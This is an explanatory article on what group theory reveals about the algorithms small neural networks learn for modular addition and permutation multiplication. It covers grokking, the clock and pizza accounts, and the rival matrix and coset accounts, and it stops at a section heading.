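# What group theory reveals about the algorithms neural networks learn on symmetric tasks

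## Groups, representations and the task of predicting a product

Group theory is the mathematics of symmetry. It studies operations, such as rotations or reshufflings, that can be carried out in succession and always undone. Since 2022, machine learning researchers have used it to study small neural networks. They train a network to combine two elements of a group, for instance to add two numbers modulo 113 or to compose two permutations of five objects, and then try to work out from the trained weights what procedure the network carries out. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers hope to do the same for the large models people use. Group tasks make claims about a network's inner workings easier to check because a short program can list the right answer to every input, which nobody can do for a large language model.

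The setting is less artificial than it sounds. Solving a Rubik's Cube means composing moves, each a group element, and tracking a body through space means composing rigid motions, as Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequential Group Composition*.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into an element of the same set and follows three rules. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). There is an identity element e such that ae = ea = a for every element a. Every element a also has an inverse a⁻¹ such that aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. For example, the numbers 0 to n − 1 form the cyclic group Cₙ under addition modulo n, which means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. Hours on a clock add this way with n = 12, so five hours after nine is two. In C₁₂, the identity is 0 and the inverse of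 5 is 7.

In S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, the order of multiplication matters, unlike in modular addition. Besides the identity, S₃ contains three swaps and two cycles. The swap (12) exchanges objects 1 and 2, and (13) and (23) work likewise. The cycle r sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and r² goes the other way. The product ab means "do b, then a", so (12)(23) = r, while (23)(12) = r². Groups in which order never matters are called abelian. The larger symmetric groups Sₙ, which contain all n! permutations of n objects, are non-abelian like S₃.

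A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. One example is H = {e, (12)}, the permutations in S₃ that leave object 3 in place. Multiplying both members of H on the left by an element g gives the left coset gH. The three left cosets are {e, (12)}, {(13), r} and {(23), r²}. They are equal in size, do not overlap, and together contain every element of the group. All members of a left coset send object 3 to the same place. Multiplying on the right gives the right cosets {e, (12)}, {(13), r²} and {(23), r}, which sort the permutations by which object ends up in place 3.

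Conjugating H by g means forming gHg⁻¹, whose elements undo g, apply a member of H, and then redo g. With g = (13) the result is {e, (23)}, the permutations that leave object 1 alone. This is H with the labels changed, and the two subgroups are called conjugate. Conjugation by any element leaves the subgroup {e, r, r²} unchanged. Mathematicians call such a subgroup normal, and its left and right cosets coincide. Here the cosets are the even permutations (those that an even number of swaps can produce) and the odd ones. In an abelian group every subgroup is normal. Modulo 12, for example, the multiples of 3 form a subgroup, and its cosets sort the numbers by their remainder on division by 3. When the modulus is prime, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group.

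### Representations and characters

Matrices also combine by an operation in which order matters, which makes them good stand-ins for group elements. A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to every element g in such a way that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). (Machine-learning papers often use "representation" for a network's internal features. Here the word has only its mathematical sense.)

For addition modulo n, let ρₖ(a) be the rotation of the plane through ka/n of a full turn. Applying ρₖ(a) and then ρₖ(b) is the same as applying ρₖ(a + b), and ρₖ(n) brings the plane back to where it started, just as n counts as 0 modulo n. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns the plane makes while a runs once through the group.

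The obvious representation of S₃ is the set of 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the coordinates of a vector. Each matrix leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged and maps the plane perpendicular to it into itself. The representation therefore splits into a one-dimensional part, where nothing changes, and a two-dimensional part, where the six permutations act as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Swaps reflect the triangle, and cycles rotate it by a third of a turn. No line in the plane is preserved by all six symmetries, so the two-dimensional part cannot split further. A representation that cannot split is called an irreducible representation, or *irrep*, and every representation of a finite group splits into irreps.

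S₃ has three of them. The trivial irrep sends everything to the number 1, the sign irrep sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1, and the standard irrep is the triangle. The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, the sum of the diagonal entries, as a function of the group element:

| Irrep of S₃ | Dimension | Identity | Each swap | Each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
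| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda use one property of this table to test for products. The character of a d-dimensional representation never exceeds d, and it equals d only where the matrix is the identity matrix. The element abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so the standard character of abc⁻¹ is 2 for the right answer c and at most 0 for every wrong one. The sign character gives a weaker test, since it equals 1 for every c with the same parity as ab.

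Over the complex numbers, a rotation through an angle θ splits into multiplication by e^(iθ) and multiplication by e^(−iθ). The irreps of Cₙ are then all one-dimensional, and there are n of them, ρₖ(a) = e^(2πika/n) for k from 0 to n − 1. Over the real numbers, frequencies k and n − k remain together in a single two-dimensional rotation. Network weights are real, so when researchers say that a neuron uses "one frequency", they usually mean such a pair.

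### Why the squared dimensions add up, and the group Fourier transform

A function on a group assigns a number to each element, so a function on S₃ is a list of six numbers, or a point in a six-dimensional space. Each entry of an irrep's matrix is also a function of the group element g. The trivial and sign irreps give one function each, and the 2 × 2 matrix of the standard irrep gives four. If the matrices preserve length, these functions are all at right angles to one another, and together they span the space of functions on the group, so 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For any finite group, the squares of the irreps' dimensions likewise sum to the number of elements.

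S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, is used often in this research. It has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares sum to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, which is 5!. As Chughtai and colleagues note, the rule needs complex numbers. It can fail over the reals, where C₅ has irreps of dimensions 1, 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 9 although the group has only five elements. Researchers can also check the sum by computer to test their tools. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), a study of the period before generalisation, does this for S₅ and every other group it uses. It also confirms that the matrices multiply correctly for all pairs of elements, with a largest error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

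The group Fourier transform rewrites a function in this basis of matrix entries. In the convention of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a function f on a group G with |G| elements has one coefficient for each irrep ρ:

F(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ f(g) ρ(g⁻¹), summing over all g in G.

The coefficient is a d × d matrix if ρ has dimension d. Nothing gets lost, because an inverse formula rebuilds the function exactly:

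f(g) = Σ d · tr(F(ρ) ρ(g)), summing over all irreps ρ.

For modular addition the irreps are the numbers e^(2πika/n), so the matrices are 1 × 1 and the trace does nothing. The definition becomes

F(k) = (1/n) Σ f(a) e^(−2πika/n), summing over a from 0 to n − 1,

which is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, the one engineers use to split a sampled sound into pure tones. (Authors differ on where to put the factor 1/|G|, and nothing hangs on it.) For a real function the coefficients at k and n − k are complex conjugates, and together they describe one cosine wave with an amplitude and a phase. On a non-abelian group the "tones" are matrix-valued, and a function on S₅ falls into seven blocks holding 1, 1, 16, 16, 25, 25 and 36 numbers.

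As an example of the transform, let f equal 1 on the subgroup H = {e, (12)} of S₃ and 0 elsewhere. The trivial coefficient is the average of f, 2/6 or 1/3. The sign coefficient is (1 − 1)/6 = 0. The standard coefficient is one sixth of the sum of the identity matrix and a reflection. That sum is twice the projection onto the mirror line, so the coefficient is one third of a projection, a matrix of rank one. The inverse formula gives 1/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 1 at the identity and 1/3 − 2 × 1/6 = 0 at either 3-cycle. The function is constant on the cosets of H and, apart from its average, has a nonzero coefficient at only one irrep. Weights with this pattern therefore have a simple description in terms of either cosets or irreps, which later caused trouble.

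If a function's values are random, the transform puts an average share of d²/|G| of the function's squared size in each irrep of dimension d. On S₅ that is under 1% for the sign irrep, about 13% for a four-dimensional irrep and 30% for the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues use these shares as the baseline for untrained embeddings, so a trained network whose weights lie almost entirely in two or three irreps has changed a great deal in training.

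### The task and the network

The standard task is to predict the product ab from an ordered pair (a, b) of group elements. Each element is entered as a one-hot vector, a list of |G| numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position reserved for that element. This encoding contains no information about the group's structure. In modular addition, for example, the vector for 3 is as far from the vector for 4 as it is from the vector for 90. The network can therefore learn about the group only from the training examples.

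Chughtai and colleagues used the following network design for S₅, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) kept it so that the results would be comparable. Each operand needs its own embedding matrix because ab and ba can differ. The two matrices turn the one-hot vectors into lists of 256 numbers. A hidden layer of 128 neurons takes weighted sums of both lists and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. An output layer turns the 128 results into 120 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction.

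Nothing nonlinear happens between an embedding and the weighted sums that follow it, so the two steps collapse into one. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accordingly write the whole network in a line. The logit for answer z, given x and y, is

bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)], summing over the neurons i.

Here lᵢ(x) and rᵢ(y) are the inputs to neuron i from the left and right operands, and uᵢ(z) is the weight connecting the neuron to answer z. (Chughtai and colleagues leave out the bias.) Because the input is one-hot, x picks out one entry from a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. This list is lᵢ, so lᵢ is a function on the group. So are rᵢ and uᵢ, and all three therefore have group Fourier transforms.

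Machine-learning researchers normally look at the columns of an embedding matrix, each of which is the vector for one group element. Stander and colleagues look at the rows instead, because each row contains one number for every group element. The same approach works for any weights or activations that have the group as one of their dimensions.

The ReLU is essential because without it each logit would be a function of x plus a function of y, and no such sum can identify the product. Marchetti and colleagues prove a version of this for sequences of any length, showing that no linear map takes the encoded elements to the encoding of their product. The bend in the ReLU is enough to help, but the reason is easier to see with squaring instead. Since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, neurons that add their inputs and square the result can together multiply s and t. He and colleagues use the square because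 it makes the equations of training tractable.

Training data come from the group's multiplication table, which has |G|² entries (12,769 for addition modulo 113 and 14,400 for S₅). Chughtai and colleagues train on a random 40% of the table, or 5,760 pairs for S₅, and test on the rest. They make 250,000 passes over the training pairs and apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. The set-up used by He and colleagues does not directly test generalisation, because they train on the complete table and leave no unseen cases. Other experiments use a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, which receives the pair as a sequence of symbols and gives its answer at the equals sign.

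### The discovery of grokking

These tasks came to attention in January 2022, when Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Grokking*, a short paper on networks that fill in the gaps of an operation table. Their transformer had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. In the best-known run, they trained it on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on the training equations was close to perfect within a thousand steps, but its accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved for the first 100,000 steps, then climbed to close to perfect near a million. Power and colleagues used the word "grokking" for this pattern, in which a network memorises its examples and generalises long afterwards.

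Power and colleagues deliberately made that curve an extreme case by switching off weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The delay is typical when the training set is close to the smallest from which the network generalises at all. With more data, the two accuracy curves run closer together. On S₅, with between 25% and 30% of the table available, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

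Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 and adding numbers modulo 96 give the same group with different labels, so a network that receives only arbitrary symbols faces the same problem in both. But grokking does not require a group. The transformer also generalised on a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, though it never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

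Power and colleagues then plotted the output weights in two dimensions. For modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. For S₅, the permutations fell into clusters, each a coset of a subgroup. Plots of this kind can mislead, and nobody had yet shown that the network computed anything with circles or cosets.

Grokking is not limited to the algorithmic tasks where it was first observed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and also removed it from the algorithmic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models without neurons. Late generalisation is therefore weak evidence that a network has found group structure, and stronger evidence has to come from the network's weights.

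### Knowing the task without knowing the algorithm

Researchers know an unusual amount for certain about a group task. The multiplication table gives the correct answers, and the inputs are few enough to test them all (14,400 for S₅ and 518,400 for S₆), so accuracy can be measured exactly. Wu and colleagues point out that this brute-force check is infeasible in any real-world setting, where there are too many inputs to list. The group also provides a natural basis for the weights, so researchers don't have to infer one from data. The group fixes the division into irreps, but the choice of axes within an irrep of dimension two or more is free, and a researcher may have to rotate the weights before they make sense.

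A network that predicts every product correctly could be using a lookup table, matrix multiplication or many other algorithms. The full multiplication table covers every possible input, so the network's outputs alone cannot show which one it uses. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, where they look for signs that networks have learned concepts such as commutativity. On an abelian group, any network that answers everything correctly gives the same answer for ab and ba, even if it only looks both up.

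Careful studies have disagreed about how these networks compute products. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks trained on S₅ turn the operands into the matrices of an irrep and multiply them. Stander and colleagues recreated the set-up and concluded that the neurons use coset membership. They added that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident" in the result. Wu and colleagues argue that both accounts missed structure in the weights, namely finite sets of vectors that an irrep permutes. They attribute the disagreement to a lack of rigorous ways to evaluate explanations.

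Chughtai and colleagues write of comparing a network's learned features with a known "ground truth", which they obtain by first reverse-engineering the algorithm. The phrase can obscure the difference between what is known about the group and what is known about the network. The irreps of S₅ are known, but that the network computes with them is an empirical finding, which could be wrong, unlike the multiplication table. The network might instead use subgroups, of which S₅ has 156, compared with 7 irreps, by Stander and colleagues' count. The mathematics describes both collections exactly but doesn't determine which of them, if either, describes what the neurons do.

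## Reverse engineering: networks trained on modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how a trained network carries out a group operation. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out a procedure from its weights.

The network takes three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and turns each into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer copies information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on a and b. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and the output weights convert it into 113 logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 passes over the data. It memorised its training pairs early and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes.

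### Addition as rotation

The embedding places every number on several circles at once. On the circle of frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa), the first column of the rotation matrix ρₖ(a). The attention layer and the neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b according to the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

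sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

This gives a point on the same circle, at the angle of the sum modulo 113. To score a candidate answer c, the output weights turn the point back by the angle of c and take the cosine of the angle that remains:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so ordinary output weights can do this step. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over a few frequencies.

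A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 6, whose sum is 2 modulo 7. The scores are as follows, with the totals worked out before rounding:

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 0.377 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to 1.599, because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. Adding k = 3, the only other frequency modulo 7, gives the correct answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5.

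Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and every other answer scores at most 2.59. Why training produces only a few frequencies is a separate question about training dynamics.

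### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix has appreciable weight at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The map from neurons to logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each of those five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the map's norm. Nanda and colleagues found that what the neurons feed into each pattern is close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which accounts for between 93% and 98% of the variance. A sum of five cosines in a + b − c, with one adjustable coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

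The ablations are stronger evidence than the regular patterns in the weights, which could be a by-product of some other computation. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raises the loss sharply. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowers the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest is noise. Deleting the part of the neurons' output that lies along the ten patterns raises the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

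The account is less certain about the middle of the network, where the multiplication happens. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raises the loss by only 3% and leaves accuracy unchanged. So the neurons' outputs do contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but either attention or the ReLU could have produced them, and later researchers disagreed about which did.

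Few researchers dispute that networks trained on modular addition learn circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) reports that the networks settle on circular embeddings and output weights, whereas a general theory of classifiers predicts that a fully trained network will place all its classes equally far apart. Researchers have also found circles and helices in pretrained language models.

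Finding the circles depends on choosing the right basis. Earlier work reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no sparse pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes this to the choice of basis. Relabelling the non-zero numbers by their discrete logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and Nguyen then describes the same rotation procedure as for addition.

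### Progress measures

Besides describing the finished network, Nanda and colleagues looked for progress measures, quantities that change gradually as an ability forms, before it shows in the network's behaviour. They used the five key frequencies to define two such measures.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the key frequencies. It measures how well the rotation procedure would do alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should raise the loss a lot if the network depends on rotation, but very little if it has memorised its examples, since memorised answers are spread over the whole spectrum.

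During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorises the training examples. Excluded loss falls together with training loss, and restricted loss stays high. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss climbs and restricted loss begins to fall, although training loss, test loss and accuracy barely change. The network is therefore coming to rely on the key frequencies even for examples it had already memorised. Test loss drops only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, a period Nanda and colleagues call cleanup, when the total size of the weights also falls sharply. In their interpretation, weight decay is removing memorised answers that are no longer needed, and test accuracy jumps suddenly after the network has built the procedure responsible.

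These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the extreme run by Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay. Weight decay therefore explains when these networks grok better than it explains grokking in general.

A bigger limitation is that both measures need the final frequencies, so nobody could have computed them at pass 5,000 without first training the network to the end and reverse engineering it. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the measures gave no way to predict when generalisation would come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes progress measures as typically derived from the completed mechanism and then applied to earlier checkpoints, and says researchers have demonstrated them most completely in grokking. Needing the completed mechanism first is a serious problem for anyone who hopes for warning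 of a dangerous ability before it appears.

### The clock and the pizza

Attention can multiply the two inputs together, because the weight the equals sign gives to a depends on both numbers and multiplies the vector for a. To see what happens without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary learned attention and some with constant attention, which just adds the two embedding vectors. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually placed the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they use different algorithms.

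They call the procedure described by Nanda and colleagues the *clock*, because it adds angles as the hour hand does. The other algorithm works inside the circle, and they named it the *pizza*. It starts from the midpoint of the two embedded numbers, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front can be negative, which puts some midpoints on the far side of the centre. The network therefore has to identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on. Doubling the angle does this, because directions half a turn apart become the same.

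Absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. (The match is exact at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and loosest in between, with 0.54 instead of 0.71 at 22.5 degrees.) An absolute value takes only two ReLU neurons, one for x and one for −x. The trained networks use a more elaborate combination of neurons than this recipe, and later work describes the whole layer as carrying out a numerical integration. The resulting score for a candidate c is

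|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The extra factor shrinks the pizza's scores when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, so the scores barely separate the correct answer from the others. If a and b are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are on a twelve-hour dial, their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum is.

In the example modulo 7, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite at k = 1, so the factor is 0.223 and the margin over the nearest rivals shrinks from 0.377 to 0.084. At k = 2 they are next to each other and the factor is 0.901. Adding the two circles gives the correct answer a score of 1.123, while the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.361. A second circle can therefore compensate where the first is weak. Zhong and colleagues saw this in their network with constant attention, which was right on 32.8% of pairs with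 only its strongest circle and on 91.4% with three circles. The network with learned attention needed only three circles to reach 100%.

Two measurements separate the algorithms automatically. One of them, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the logit's responses to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm receives only the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses are identical. In the clock algorithm, the response to a change in one operand depends on the other operand. The network with constant attention scored 99.37%, and the one with learned attention scored 33.36%.

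*Distance irrelevance* tests for the extra factor. It is the average spread of the correct answers' logits within groups that share the same a − b, divided by their overall spread. A low value means that most of the variation comes from the distance between the two numbers, as the pizza formula requires. The scores were 0.17 for constant attention and 0.85 for learned attention. On isolated circles from the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

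Zhong and colleagues then mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions. As the share of learned attention grew, the trained networks switched from pizza-like to clock-like scores, and wider networks switched at a larger share. This is good evidence that architecture affects how a network adds, but weaker evidence that there are exactly two algorithms. Some networks fell in between, and in the network with learned attention the correct answers' logits varied with a + b, which the clock formula does not predict.

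The comparison also covers only a minority of the networks. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and about 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed the test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

### One approximate algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks trained on modular addition all approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, even when small changes to a network seem to produce unrelated algorithms. If the algorithms really were unrelated, there would be little hope of learning general lessons from studying networks one at a time.

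The Chinese remainder theorem lets us replace a calculation modulo a composite number with several smaller ones. Modulo 12, for example, the only number with remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4 is 11. Each remainder specifies a coset, and the answer is the one element the cosets share. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, so the method seems not to apply to 59 or 113. To extend it to primes, McCracken and colleagues define *approximate cosets*, which are sets of numbers that lie close together when all the numbers are arranged around a circle in the order that suits a given frequency.

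Frequency 2 modulo 7, for example, places the numbers around a circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, each 4 more than the last modulo 7. The wave cos(4πx/7) is positive at 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on this circle but not in the usual order, and these three numbers form an approximate coset. A neuron tuned to this wave indicates roughly where on the circle a number lies, and neurons of several frequencies together narrow the answer down to a single number.

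The argument rests on what they call a *simple neuron*. Its input is a cosine in a plus a cosine in b, both of the same frequency, and its output weights are a cosine in c. (A fixed relation connects the phases of the three waves, and the theory of training explains where it comes from.) If networks contain such neurons, a theorem says how many frequencies they need. Let n be the modulus, and draw m frequencies at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer then beats every other by more than δm, provided that

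m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for n = 113, and thirteen are enough for n = 1,000,000. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, like the number of factors that the exact theorem can use. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in networks trained on a wide range of prime and composite moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well for both types of transformer and for ordinary multilayer networks.

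McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers and checked whether the networks stayed accurate. In networks without attention, sums of a wave in a and a wave in b worked in every layer. In transformers, these sums worked in the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in a + b. Nanda and colleagues fitted neurons with polynomials of degree two, but they fitted the output of the ReLU, while McCracken and colleagues fitted its input. A ReLU applied to a sum of two waves produces products of them, so both fits can be right about the same neuron.

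A network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learns all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The vocabulary of cosets adds little by itself. Any wave is positive on a stretch of its circle, so a neuron whose input is a single wave must be active on an approximate coset, which the definition even allows to be the whole group. The empirical claims are that the neurons are simple and that the number of frequencies is logarithmic. Nanda and colleagues' procedure, with its five parallel frequencies, fits both. The best evidence for something closer to the real theorem comes from addition modulo 66, where exact cosets exist and every architecture favoured frequencies that produce them. Even there, networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others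 that matched no exact coset, and the researchers could see no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron.

In *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026) extend the account to groups whose elements are lists of numbers, added position by position modulo a prime p. They report that the networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese remainder theorem and that neurons are active only on coset structures. The cosets are exact in these groups, but a neuron that uses a single irrep respects them automatically, because every nontrivial irrep is constant on the cosets of a subgroup. A more informative finding is that the strength of a neuron's response follows the Lee metric, which takes the shorter way around the circle in each position and adds up the steps. *Deep neural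 networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* makes a similar case for the symmetry groups of regular polygons, which are non-abelian.

### Comparing the shapes

In December 2025, members of the same team tested the clock and the pizza more directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken et al., 2025). They grouped all the neurons of one frequency and examined the shape that those neurons' inputs trace out over every pair (a, b). They found that the clock and the pizza are not distinct.

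If every neuron is simple, the neurons as a group can trace out only a few shapes. When each neuron's two waves have the same phase, its input depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, and the group traces out a filled disc, which is the pizza. When the phases are independent, the neurons represent a and b separately and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A clock would trace out a circle, because all pairs with the same sum would map to the same point.

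Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the two types of transformer with two simpler networks, one that adds the embeddings before its hidden layer and one that places them side by side. For the supposed clock, they used a trained network that Zhong and colleagues had released themselves. In both transformers and the network that adds, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was a disc. Only the network with side-by-side inputs gave a torus. In networks with more layers, later layers turned the disc into a circle.

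They also trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which input pair (a, b) each neuron responded to most strongly. In both transformers, these peaks clustered around the diagonal a = b, as they do when phases match. The statistical distance between the two transformers' distributions was 0.034, compared with 0.172 between the learned-attention transformer and the side-by-side network.

The theorem behind this classification assumes that every neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b, which already excludes a wave in a + b and therefore the clock. The case for the classification thus rests on the measurements, which still show some difference between the two transformers. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, the distance between them was 0.775, compared with 0.034 for neuron peaks on the same kind of scale.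 They argue that the measure tracks how far a neuron's two phases differ, and some individual networks of the two types remain indistinguishable by it. They also found a few first-layer neurons that do respond to a + b, but only in networks with learned attention, where attention acts as a weak source of multiplication.

The evidence now favours one family of solutions over two separate algorithms. In most of the one-layer transformers studied, with either kind of attention, the neurons receive something close to the sum of two points on a circle, and the ReLU does most of the multiplying. Learned attention does a little more of it and makes the scores less dependent on the distance between a and b. The claim by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" describes the typical first layer, but it is too strong if it means that no neuron computes a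 wave in a + b before the ReLU. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives a more careful account in which both architectures contain both motifs, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like terms in later layers and in the logits.

The clock is still a safe description of the network's inputs and outputs, meaning the circles in the embedding and the cosines in the logits. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds a "multilingual" version of the addition task, treats it as the known mechanism of the original transformer. The paper also describes the network as comparing a point for a + b with each answer. It is not safe to add this and conclude that attention produced that point.

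## Reverse engineering: two rival accounts of networks that multiply permutations

Researchers have disagreed more about how networks multiply permutations than about how they do modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that their S₅ network multiplies matrices. A year later, Stander and colleagues trained the same small network and concluded that its neurons instead detect which cosets the product belongs to.

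### The matrix account

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the rotation procedure for modular addition to every finite group. They call the result *group composition via representations*. For an irrep ρ it has three steps:

1. Turn the operands a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), which is the character of abc⁻¹.

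The embeddings can carry out step 1 as a lookup table, since there are only 120 elements. The output weights can carry out step 3, as they do for modular addition. Only step 2 has to multiply two varying quantities together, and the ReLU layer does this.

The score peaks at c = ab because no character exceeds its value at the identity. To prove this, take any element g of a group with n elements. Combining n copies of g gives the identity, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix, and each eigenvalue of ρ(g) has nth power 1. The eigenvalues therefore lie on the unit circle, where real parts are at most 1 and only the number 1 has real part 1. The trace is the sum of the d eigenvalues, so for a real matrix it is at most d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. In that case ρ(g) is the identity matrix, because a matrix with a power equal to the identity can be diagonalised.

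With g = abc⁻¹, the correct answer gets the top score, d. If ρ is *faithful*, meaning it assigns different matrices to different elements, every wrong answer scores lower. The sign irrep is not faithful, which is why it tests only parity. For modular addition, the character is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found.

On S₅, the score from the standard irrep for a candidate answer c is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. This score is the standard character of abc⁻¹. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the objects that stay in place, and removing the trivial part, as on S₃, subtracts 1. The correct answer scores 4 because it matches ab on all five objects. Two different permutations of five objects agree on at most three, so a wrong answer scores at most 2.

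### Evidence from one network

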